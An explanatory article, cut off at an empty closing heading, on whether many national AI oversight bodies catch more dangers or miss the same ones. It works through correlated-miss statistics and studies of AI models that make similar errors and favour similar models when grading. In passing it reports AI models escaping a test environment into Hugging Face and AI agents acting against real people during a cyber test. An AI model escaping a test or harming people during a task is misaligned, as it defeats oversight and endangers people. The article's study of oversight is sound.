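# Do many national AI oversight bodies catch more dangers, or miss the same ones?

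## The national bodies and the case for having many of them

A national AI oversight body is a government-backed organisation that tests, monitors or supervises AI systems, whether or not it has legal powers. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. As of December 2026, nine countries and the European Union have such a body and meet in a common network, while China makes its own arrangements. Most are technical offices that concentrate on the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They try to find out whether such a model could help someone break into a hospital's computers or make a pathogen, and whether people could lose control of it.

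An additional body makes it more likely that somebody notices a danger if it overlooks different things from the others. Supporters of this arrangement often assume that every additional body helps, but ten bodies that all overlook the same things would find little more than one. How much they overlook in common depends on how they work, so it helps to start with what one body does when a new model arrives.

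### How a body examines a model

Suppose a national body wants to find out, before a model's release, whether the model could carry out a cyberattack. The developer first has to give the body access, usually through a private connection to the model. The version it provides may be unfinished, or the testers may have too little time. If the dangerous skill appears only in the version later released to the public, the testers could not have found it.

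Next the body chooses its tests. The first point of agreement that members of the common network list in the British AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* is that evaluators should specify what they are looking for before they design anything. To test whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, they might give it a series of short puzzles, each with one flaw to exploit, or build an imitation of a company's network and see whether the model can get through it from end to end. A model could do badly at the puzzles but well at the long intrusion. The French institute, INESIA, advises evaluators who are short of time and computing power to start with light tests and go deeper only where they see a signal, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). This is sensible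 advice, but evaluators who follow it will not investigate a danger that gives no signal in the light tests.

Elicitation comes next. Evaluators try to bring out the most a model can do during a test by rewording their instructions, adjusting the model's settings and connecting it to software tools. Britain's AI Security Institute gave AI agents (models that take actions by themselves) internet access in its own cyber tests because a real attacker would have it (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Attackers can spend months working out how to get the best from a model, so evaluators who stop after a few days may underestimate what it can do.

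Scoring can also go wrong. If a tool crashes during an attempt, a program that checks only the final answer will record that the model failed. The network's members therefore want evaluators to check their results even when resources are limited, for instance by reading transcripts of what the model did.

Suppose the model completes 12 of 40 attack tasks. One team could see that score as a warning, and another could see it as a mediocre result. Some evaluators interpret scores using a risk model, a theory of how the skill they measured could lead to harm in the world. Whether evaluations should use one was still an open question among the network's members in February 2026.

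When the body writes its report, it can leave out a danger that its testers found. The Canadian institute argues for as much transparency as possible, but would withhold hazardous data and the details of successful jailbreaks, which are inputs that defeat a model's safeguards. Withholding this information protects the public from misuse, but also keeps other evaluators from learning what to look for.

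The last step is action. A body with legal powers may be able to order a change, while one without them can tell the developer or warn its own ministers. The British institute warned ministers on 29 November 2026, in a letter about the whole field rather than one model. The letter said that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Prime Minister Andy Burnham read from it to a parliamentary committee the next day, according to the transcript published by Byrne (2026) in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham also announced a new cabinet committee on AI. The companies received only a request to be transparent and responsible, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

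### Misses, false alarms and independence

A miss occurs when a body examines a model but does not find a danger that is there. A false alarm occurs when it reports a danger that is not there.

When two friends proofread a wedding invitation, each can miss an error or raise a false alarm. The first friend misses an error if she passes over "Febuary", and raises a false alarm if she crosses out "accommodation", which is spelled correctly. The friends are statistically independent if her missing a particular error makes the second friend no more likely to miss it. But if both learned the spelling "Febuary" from the same teacher, or both got a printout with the bottom line cut off, the second reading adds little, however carefully each of them reads.

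A body can be free of political and commercial influence and still lack independence in this sense, because it can make the same mistakes as other bodies. A danger that a body never looked for is a gap in its coverage rather than a miss, and another body can fill that gap without being any better at testing.

### The bodies in December 2026

The British body has the earliest origins. The government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. It is now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and its own pages describe it as a directorate of the Department of Science, Innovation, and Technology. The United States also announced its institute in November 2023, and Japan established one in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that all three were technical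 government bodies with no regulatory powers.

On 21 November 2024, ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Four came from Asia and the Pacific (Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia), three from Europe (Britain, France and the EU), two from North America (the United States and Canada) and one from Africa (Kenya). The Network's mission statement (2024) describes a forum with four priorities: research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. On testing, the members planned to work towards common practices, and said this might include joint exercises and sharing the results of domestic evaluations "as appropriate". The statement gives the Network no power to issue orders to developers or members.

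In December 2025 the members confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The new name drops the word "safety", and the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of testing. The same ten members met in Seoul in 2026, around the time they completed their first shared guidance for evaluators. They still pursue national aims. NIST (2026), the US standards agency to which the American body belongs, wrote that the body would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions.

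The members differ most in whether they can require testing or need the developer's consent. UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. It relies on developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. That goodwill came into doubt in September 2026, when the White House asked developers to temporarily withhold new models from UK AISI.

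By contrast, the EU AI Office, the European Commission's AI supervisor, has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. (It acts for a union of states but counts here as one national body.) It can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101), according to the Yicai reporter 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the fines reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million and that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, reports Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

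Legal powers alone are not enough to find dangers. The Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company's blog post. The new powers were still some days from taking effect, so the episode is little evidence of how well they work, but it shows how much a supervisor may depend on what a developer decides to publish.

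The American body has changed its name more than once and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Until recently it was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models in August 2026, but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared.

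China is outside the Network. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues described a separate Chinese AI Safety Network, which linked several organisations working on AI safety, and found little government involvement and no public news of its activities. Their description is now old and leaves out regulation. Since August 2023, China has required providers of many public-facing generative AI services to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities.

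| Body | Powers | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | None to compel access; tests by consent | Testing advanced models, often before release; research; coordinating the Network |
| CAISSI (United States) | No regulatory powers; voluntary framework | Assessing new models; measurement and testing standards |
| EU AI Office | Can demand documents and access, order changes and impose fines | Enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models |
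| Japan's AI Safety Institute | No regulatory powers (as of 2024) | Evaluations and developing standards |
| Chinese AI Safety Network (outside the Network) | None known; few government links in 2024 | Linking Chinese organisations that work on AI safety |

### The case for many bodies

Only one body has to find a danger for it to be fixed, provided that body shares what it finds. If testers in Singapore discover a way to strip a model of its safeguards and tell the developer, the developer can repair the model for everybody, even if nine other bodies found nothing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that UK AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities in advanced models before their release. No team, even a relatively well-funded one like UK AISI, has the people or time to test everything, but a second team may cover some of what the first leaves out.

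Some bodies might also not think to look for certain dangers. The Network's members agree that safeguards may work differently across languages and cultures. A model that refuses a request in English might grant it in Swahili or Korean, and testers in Nairobi or Seoul are well placed to find out. Governments also worry about different threats. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the Act requires providers of the most advanced models to address harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights, cybersecurity and loss of human control. A body with a narrower mandate might never test for manipulation or threats to rights. In such cases, extra bodies help by testing for dangers that others don't, and they would help even if all the bodies were equally prone to error.

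Recent events support the argument from politics. CAISSI's director left within days of starting in April 2026, a successor resigned after a few months, and in November the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Former officials told the Associated Press, in the story that ABC News carried, that the centre's staff had recently begun reporting informally to the White House. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed news of a plan to move three senior officials there. Critics fear that someone could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money. A second body that answers to a different government is useful whichever side is right, and even if nobody has tampered with a finding.

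Industry can also capture an oversight body. Araujo and colleagues reported a concern that the first institutes' close relations with developers, though productive, might affect the institutes' impartiality. When there are many institutes, a company that wins over one still has to deal with the others.

When there are several bodies, the others can also keep working if one stops. In August 2026 UK AISI reported that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people during one of its cyber tests. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its evaluation work only around the end of September. If it had been the only government body running such tests, no government would have been running them in those weeks. People who used to read the American centre's reports can at least still read the British ones.

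Another benefit, which advocates could make more of, is that disagreement between bodies can reveal mistakes. When two bodies examine the same model for the same danger and reach opposite conclusions, at least one of them has made a mistake, which might have passed for a sound result if only one body had examined the model.

Ten bodies would give worthwhile protection against capture and closure even if they all ran identical tests, but they would not catch more dangers, which is the rival view's starting point. Bodies that use the same tools, as several already do, and see only what the same developers show them may all miss the same fault. Ten clean reports would then be little better evidence than one, and ministers who took them for ten independent assurances would be worse informed than if they had read only the first.

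## The arithmetic of adding another monitor

The case for ten bodies over one rests on simple multiplication. If each body misses a danger with probability p, and their misses are independent, then n bodies all miss it with probability pⁿ. If mediocre bodies each miss 40% of the dangers they look for, two would both miss 16% (0.4 × 0.4), three would all miss 6.4%, and ten would all miss about 0.01%, or one danger in 10,000. If misses were independent, governments with enough testers would hardly need to care how good each one was.

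The 40% is only an illustration, like the other round figures that follow. The calculation also assumes that the bodies miss dangers independently. If they tend to miss the same ones, pⁿ understates the chance that all of them miss a danger, and with ten bodies it can do so by a factor of nearly two thousand.

### Two bodies whose misses overlap

Statisticians measure the overlap with a correlation, ρ (the Greek letter rho). It is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when two equally good bodies miss exactly the same dangers. It is negative when each body tends to catch what the other misses. If the two bodies miss with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the probability that both miss is

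p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The term before the plus sign is the share of dangers both bodies would miss if their misses were independent, and the term after it is the effect of overlap. If each body misses 40% of dangers and their misses have a correlation of 0.375, the share both miss is 0.16 + 0.375 × 0.24 = 0.25, or 25% instead of 16%.

Body B misses 40% of all dangers, but it misses 62.5% of the dangers that Body A has already missed (25 out of every 40). The same problem arises in medical testing. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests tend to agree, the second is less sensitive among the infected people whom the first has missed. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) works through the example of a stool test that detects 90% of bowel cancers. Taking the test twice would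 detect 99% if the results were independent, but only 94.5% if they had a correlation of 0.5.

Assuming independence underestimates shared misses by a larger factor when the bodies are good. Two bodies that each miss 5% of dangers would both miss the same 0.25% if they were independent. With the same correlation of 0.375, they would both miss about 2%, eight times as much. For the mediocre pair above, the figure with correlation was only about one and a half times the independent one.

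Often nobody knows how correlated the bodies' misses are. Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, use inequalities that hold however the tests depend on each other. For two bodies that each miss 40% of dangers, these inequalities allow a joint miss rate anywhere from 0% to 40%. The joint rate cannot exceed either body's own rate, so adding a body cannot make a miss more likely as long as one alarm is enough. Supporters of many bodies are right about this, and the disagreement is over how much each extra body adds.

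### A cause they all share

A theory of why oversight bodies miss the same dangers helps in extending the calculation from two bodies to ten. The simplest comes from engineers who design safety systems with backups. A flood that disables the main pump will probably disable the backup pump beside it. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, define such events as multiple failures due to a shared cause, and credit the nuclear industry with leading the work on them since the 1970s.

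Applied to oversight, the common-cause model has two parts. With probability γ (gamma), something blinds every body at once. Otherwise each body misses by itself, independently of the rest, with probability q. All n bodies then miss with probability

γ + (1 − γ)qⁿ

As the number of bodies, n, grows, qⁿ approaches zero but γ stays the same, so the joint miss rate never falls below γ.

Suppose that for one danger in five, the developer has given every body an unfinished version of the model in which the danger does not yet appear, so γ is 0.2. Suppose also that each body misses a quarter of the remaining dangers, so q is 0.25. A single body then misses 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4 of all dangers. This is the same 40% as before, so someone looking at only one body would notice no difference.

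| Number of bodies | All miss, if independent | All miss, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 25% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 21.3% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 20.0% |

Of every hundred dangers, the second body catches 15 that the first missed, so it is well worth having. The third catches about four more, and the tenth adds about two in a million.

A shared cause can be mundane. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes software that processed a catalogue of satellites and derived its results by two paths, so that each could check the other. Both paths imported the same list of status codes, which label what each object in orbit is doing. Whoever drew up the list had wrongly guessed the meaning of some codes from the data. Because the two paths could never disagree about a code, the errors passed every comparison, and a third path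 with the same list would have agreed with them too. The errors were found on a second pass over the data, which began only because the results "felt thin". One of the checks that exposed them was reading the catalogue's own definitions.

A body that the shared cause does not affect would help. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies the common-cause model to AI systems that audit other AI systems, and argues that one auditor from outside the shared cause can beat an unlimited number from inside it. Suppose an outsider also misses 40% of dangers, but its misses are independent of those of the ten bodies in the example. Pairing it with just one of them gives a joint miss rate of 16%, lower than the 20% for all ten together. Replacing one of the ten with the outsider lowers the group's rate from 20% to 8%. A government deciding whether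 to set up an eleventh body should therefore ask whether the shared cause would affect the new body too.

### How many bodies ten are worth

People often summarise all this in one figure, the effective number of bodies. It is the number of independent bodies that would carry the same information as the correlated ones that exist:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from survey research, where ten members of one household give a pollster less information than ten strangers do. In the common-cause model, ρ equals γ(1 − q) divided by a single body's miss rate. In the example that is 0.2 × 0.75 / 0.4 = 0.375, the correlation used for the pair. Ten bodies with that correlation are equivalent to 10 / 4.375, or about 2.3, independent ones. More bodies would barely help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which here is about 2.7. Effective numbers this low occur in practice. *Nine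 Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports about 2.2 for a panel of nine AI models that graded text.

The effective number is easy to misuse, though, because it measures the value of averaging opinions. If ten bodies each estimated how risky a model was and a minister took the average, some of their errors would cancel out. The formula gives the number of independent estimates that would leave the same uncertainty. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) similarly cautions that the number describes the averaging of errors on a standardised scale. It doesn't measure how well the bodies catch dangers, since that takes only one alarm and involves no averaging.

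Together, the ten bodies miss 20% of dangers, whereas the formula pⁿ gives 12% when n is the effective number of bodies, 2.3. Only 1.8 independent bodies would be needed to match the ten at raising at least one alarm, so the effective number overstates how well they do. With a different source of correlation, it can greatly understate how well they do.

### Dangers that are hard for everyone

Suppose the bodies removed every shared cause of missed dangers. They use different tools, examine the same finished model and never talk to one another. Would their misses then be independent?

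*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that separately written programs do not, in general, fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee wrote it for NASA when engineers hoped to make flight software safer by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. Their central idea is what later authors call the difficulty function, θ(x), which is the proportion of all possible teams whose program would fail on input x. This proportion is close to zero for some inputs and much higher for others.

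Eckhardt and Lee explain the consequence with two similar coins. Each lands tails with probability 0.4 under some conditions and 0.6 under others, and the two sets of conditions are equally common, so each coin lands tails half the time overall. When both are tossed under the same conditions, they both land tails 26% of the time rather than 25%, even though neither toss influences the other, because a tail on one coin makes it more likely that the 0.6 conditions hold. Similarly, if Body A has missed a danger, that danger is probably one of the harder ones to catch, so Body B is more likely to miss it too.

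For two teams that work separately, the probability that both fail is the square of the average difficulty plus its variance:

E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Separate teams fail independently only if every case is equally hard, because only then is the variance in difficulty zero. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications. Even if cases are easy on average, failures aren't independent when some cases are harder than others. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) give a small invented example in which a single program fails on 0.58% of demands. If two programs failed independently, they would both fail on 0.0034% of demands, but in the example they both fail on 0.37%, about 110 times as often.

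The difference remains large even when no input is very hard. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, at most a tenth of programmers would mishandle any given input. Even so, a majority vote needs seventeen programs to push the failure rate below one in a billion, compared with five if the programs failed independently.

Separate national bodies may therefore not be independent checks. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, points out that two organisations can be independent in technology, management and money, as a common engineering standard requires, and still share blind spots because they license the same AI model. Eckhardt and Lee's result is more discouraging because it applies even to teams that share only the problem.

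Adding bodies can help more than it did in the example with the shared cause, even when the correlation is the same. Suppose half of all dangers are hard, so that each body misses 70% of them, and half are easy, so that each misses 10%. One body misses 40% overall, and two together miss 25% (the average of 0.49 and 0.01). Both rates match the example with the shared cause, as does the correlation of 0.375. But ten bodies together now miss only 1.4%, where the ten with the shared cause missed 20%, and an eleventh would still help. These ten catch as many dangers as about 4.6 independent bodies would, twice the effective number of 2.3.

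The two examples differ in their worst cases. In one, each new body has a 30% chance of catching a hard danger (θ = 0.7 in the difficulty function), so enough bodies will eventually find most of them. In the other, a shared cause hides the danger from every new body (θ = 1), so adding more doesn't help. Single bodies and pairs of bodies miss dangers at the same rates in both examples, so measuring those rates can't tell the two apart. Much of the disagreement about whether more bodies help is about whether the worst dangers are hard to find or hidden by a shared cause, and these are the dangers testers know least about.

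### Working differently on purpose

In Eckhardt and Lee's model all the teams come from one pool, so what is hard for one is hard for the rest. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens when teams have to use different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the probability that both teams fail becomes

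E[θ₁]E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

The last term is the covariance, which is positive when the same cases are hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, so two deliberately different methods could in theory miss the same case less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose half of all dangers show up when a model attacks computers and half when it manipulates people in conversation. Body A specialises in computers and misses 10% of the computer dangers and 70% of the conversational ones. Body B specialises in conversation, and its miss rates are reversed. Each misses 40% overall, like the bodies in the earlier examples. But on either kind of danger, the probability that both miss is 0.1 × 0.7, or 7%. If their overall misses were independent, both would miss 16% of dangers, and two bodies with the same speciality would both miss 25%.

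With more bodies, the mix matters as well as the number. Four bodies like A would jointly miss 12% of dangers. Three like A and one like B would miss 1.8%, and two of each would miss 0.5%. Littlewood and Miller proved a general version of this: if the methods are equally good in the relevant respects and one success is enough, it is best to use all the methods and spread the teams across them as evenly as possible. Five teams with three methods would split two, two and one. A country thinking of copying the most admired existing institute might therefore add more by choosing a different method.

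Littlewood and colleagues doubted that anybody could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application, and thought this result might prove to be little more than a mathematical curiosity. They thought a smaller benefit was realistic. Different methods will nearly always have somewhat different difficulty functions. Even if these are positively correlated, two teams using different methods should fail together less often than two teams using the same method, provided the individual teams are just as reliable.

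That proviso matters because a new body can have different weaknesses from the existing one and still find too few dangers to add much. Suppose Body C misses 60% of the conversational dangers and all of the computer ones. Its weaknesses are mostly the opposite of Body A's, so their miss rates have a negative covariance. But A and C together miss 26% of dangers, slightly more than two copies of A would.

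### Whose alarm counts

All the joint miss rates so far apply when a single alarm is enough for governments to act. Governments could instead wait until most bodies agree, or until all of them do. The choice affects both misses and false alarms, and medical testers have often faced it. Böttcher and colleagues describe surveys of how many people had caught Covid-19. Researchers in Santiago used four tests and counted a person as positive if any test was positive. Researchers in Vienna used three and required all of them to be positive.

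If each of n bodies independently raises a false alarm with probability f, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, and the probability that they all do is fⁿ. The false-alarm rate under the majority rule lies between these two, and is the sum of the probabilities of every combination in which more than half the bodies raise an alarm. The table uses the shared-cause example for misses and assumes that each body independently raises false alarms on 5% of harmless models.

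| Rule | Misses, 3 bodies | False alarms, 3 bodies | Misses, 10 bodies | False alarms, 10 bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any alarm counts | 21% | 14% | 20% | 40% |
| More than half must agree | 33% | 0.7% | 26% | 0.0003% |
| All must agree | 66% | 0.01% | 95% | practically none |

A single body misses 40% of dangers and raises a false alarm in 5% of safe cases. If an alarm from any one body counts, going from three bodies to ten hardly reduces the misses but nearly triples the false alarms. Because the misses have a shared cause, the extra bodies catch few new dangers, but they still add false alarms of their own.

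False alarms are a bigger burden if real dangers are rare. Suppose one model in twenty has the danger. When a single body raises an alarm, it is right 39% of the time. When at least one of ten bodies raises an alarm, the danger is real less than 10% of the time. Officials who keep chasing false alarms may stop taking any alarms seriously, including the real ones.

Correlation between the bodies does, however, reduce false alarms. If all ten used the same faulty scoring program and always raised their false alarms together, the rate under the any-alarm rule would stay at 5%. Fanshawe and colleagues describe the same effect in medicine: when any positive result counts, correlation between two tests makes the pair miss more sick people but wrongly flag fewer healthy ones. In their data on the bowel cancer test, taking it a second time produced about 37 extra false positives per 1,000 and found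 no additional cancers, although only ten of the patients had cancer, too few to settle the matter. More diverse bodies will therefore catch more dangers between them but also raise more false alarms.

Requiring a majority is a sensible compromise in the table, but it can work badly for dangers that most bodies miss. In the earlier example, each body misses 70% of hard dangers and 10% of easy ones. A majority vote of three bodies misses 78% of the hard ones, because the bodies that overlook such a danger usually outvote those that find it. Overall, the three miss 40.6% of dangers, slightly more than one body alone. As more bodies are added, that figure rises towards 50%, because the vote misses nearly every hard danger and catches nearly every easy one. Eckhardt and Lee found the same effect in software and constructed cases in which adding programs to the vote made the system less reliable.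 Using different methods doesn't guarantee a better result. Littlewood and colleagues note that when two out of three programs have to be right, three deliberately varied programs can do worse than three written by the same method.

Requiring unanimity is even worse. With ten bodies, it misses 95% of dangers, because one mistaken all-clear cancels nine correct alarms. An international network that published only warnings that all its members agreed on would be using this rule, even if its members thought of it as consensus, and each country that joined would make a warning less likely.

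Governments can avoid much of this trade-off if any body's alarm triggers a closer look, and the result of that look decides whether anyone restricts the model. If the closer look confirms 95% of the real dangers and clears 90% of the false alarms, the ten bodies miss 24% of dangers instead of 20%, but their false alarm rate falls from 40% to 4%, lower than a single body's. This approach should suit AI testing fairly well, because a tester who has found a way past a model's safeguards can usually show others how to repeat it.

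## How often separate evaluators make the same mistakes

The examples so far used invented correlations. Measuring a real one for national bodies would require a record of which dangers each body missed, and no such record appears to exist. But researchers have counted shared mistakes within other groups of evaluators: programmers who worked separately, AI models from rival companies, and AI systems that search for planted faults.

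### Programmers and coding agents

The engineers who first proposed taking a vote among separately written programs assumed that the programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave 27 students at two universities the same specification, and each student wrote a version of the program without talking to the others. The program used radar readings to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, a decision that required a lot of geometry. Each version had to pass 200 trial cases before the researchers ran it on a million random ones.

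*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) describes the individual versions as extremely reliable, but two or more versions failed on the same input much more often than if their failures had been independent. A few kinds of mistake, mainly in the geometry, caused most of these shared failures.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. They ran 23 AI models inside five agent systems and had each model write the program in three languages, for 69 attempts. Of these, 48 passed the trial cases, and 27 of the 48 got all million inputs right. From each version's failure rate, Ron and colleagues calculated that two or more versions would fail on the same input 115 times if failures were independent, but this happened 429 times.

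Using a different agent or language did little to prevent shared failures. The versions that failed at all formed 210 pairs, and in 121 of these, both versions failed on exactly the same inputs. Different agent systems had written the two versions in 87 of those 121 pairs.

Most of the overlap came from one mistake. Each version had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a much smaller circle can contain them when they form a long, flat triangle. A few other failures occurred because the specification was ambiguous about how to measure an angle.

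Combining versions still helped a lot. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three and let the majority decide each case. Average failures per million fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group. Part of this improvement came from outvoting one version that failed 10,469 times per million. Without it, the average for single versions would have been about 173.

Voting was much less effective against the mistake with the circle. About 68% of the groups had no failures, but nearly all the others failed on the same 419 inputs, because at least two of their three members had made that mistake. The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 versions made the mistake and 30 did not.

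The result would look even better if one correct version were enough. All three members share the mistake in only about 5% of groups, while at least two share it in 31%. If ten versions were picked at random, all ten would share it less than once in 100,000 draws. Overseers can sometimes rely on a single correct version, but a voting program can't, because it can't identify which version is right.

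### AI models that answer and grade

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two AI models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. It uses data from two leaderboards, which rank models by their test scores. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. The models agreed 60% of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

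Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and design. One model from Google and another from the company Writer have no publicly stated connection, but they gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

This measure shows how similar two models' wrong answers are, rather than how often they fail together. A national body has missed a danger regardless of which wrong conclusion its testers reached. The similarity matters more when one model grades another, because a grader that would have made the same mistake will mark it as correct. Kim and colleagues found that every model they used as a grader overrated models less accurate than itself.

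They also simulated a job market in which 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. Around 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if every employer had picked at random. Some of the rejected applicants were no doubt unsuitable, so the 20% includes correct rejections as well as shared errors, but it shows that adding more evaluators may change little.

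Raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity, because two good models agree mostly by both being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a chance-adjusted score:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The observed agreement on a question is calculated by multiplying the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adding up the results. These values are then averaged over all the questions. Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree, either because both are right or because they happen to pick the same wrong option. Suppose two models each get 70% of four-option questions right. Their chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + (0.3 × 0.3)/3, or 52%. If they actually agree on 76%, κ is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.5. A κ of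 0 means the models agree no more often than expected by chance, and the maximum is 1.

By this measure, leading models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Goel and colleagues also had nine models grade other models' written answers, and all nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, though the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, with 51% against 41%.

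The panel that Kohli found to be worth only 2.2 independent votes had nine models from seven companies. They read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human readers had chosen. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs; if their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one. When the nine were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. A majority vote of the panel got 72.0% right, and its best single member got 71.8%. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

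Kohli also estimates that a human panel is worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, roughly double the models' score. This comparison is weaker than it looks, partly because Kohli simulated the panel by drawing ten answers per item from the pooled human answers, as if the readers were interchangeable. The bigger problem is that the same readers supplied the correct answers. If the models' answers all differ from most people's, that counts as a shared error even when the models' answer is better, and the models labelled items as contradictions far more often than the readers did. On another test, with a fixed correct answer for each item, the panel of models was worth 2.0 votes. The low figure for AI models therefore doesn't depend on the human readers, but there is no human figure for that test.

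### Hard questions or shared habits?

Nikhil Garg, who co-wrote the leaderboard study, later worked on a paper that casts doubt on what such studies show. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) points out that nobody can say models agree too much without first deciding how much agreement to expect. The baselines used by Kim and Goel ignore differences in difficulty between questions, and those differences are enough to make unrelated models fail together, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for programs.

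A forecasting study shows how much a baseline can matter. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three AI models to forecast 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro compares this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, taken from earlier research. But each error was the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome was the same for all three models. If two forecasters said 50% every time, for unrelated reasons, their errors would have a correlation of 1. The 0.77 therefore doesn't show how far the models depart from independence.

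Jo and colleagues reanalyzed both leaderboards using a method from exam scoring that assigns a difficulty to each question and an ability to each model. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

That would settle the matter if the difficulty of the questions were known, but the method has to estimate it from the models' own answers. If all the models share a weakness, the questions that expose it look hard. Jo and colleagues showed this by analysing OpenAI's models alone. The models no longer seemed correlated, although they probably share much of their design and training. The correlation returned as the researchers added other companies' models. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

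They conclude that the Helm data can't show whether the models have shared habits. The Hugging Face data are clearer, because the models fell into two clusters that matched their developers more closely than their accuracy or the subjects they were good at. Accuracy and subject strengths therefore don't explain all of the similarity on that leaderboard.

The counts of joint failures are the same whether the cause was hard cases or shared habits among the testers. Two or more programs failed on each of 429 inputs, and nine graders were all wrong about 51 pairs of sentences. A danger that every oversight body misses also does the same harm in either case. But the cause affects the remedy, because adding more bodies of the same kind helps with dangers that are hard to find but not with those hidden by shared habits.

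Kohli's result is more convincing than most because Kohli measured difficulty by how much the human readers disagreed. Shuffling each model's errors among questions of similar difficulty cut the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.06, so most of the overlap had little to do with what people find hard. Some sentences may be hard for AI models in particular, but that is close to what people mean by a shared blind spot.

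It is less certain that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Better models get mostly hard questions wrong, and that alone could make their mistakes more alike.

### Different makers and different methods

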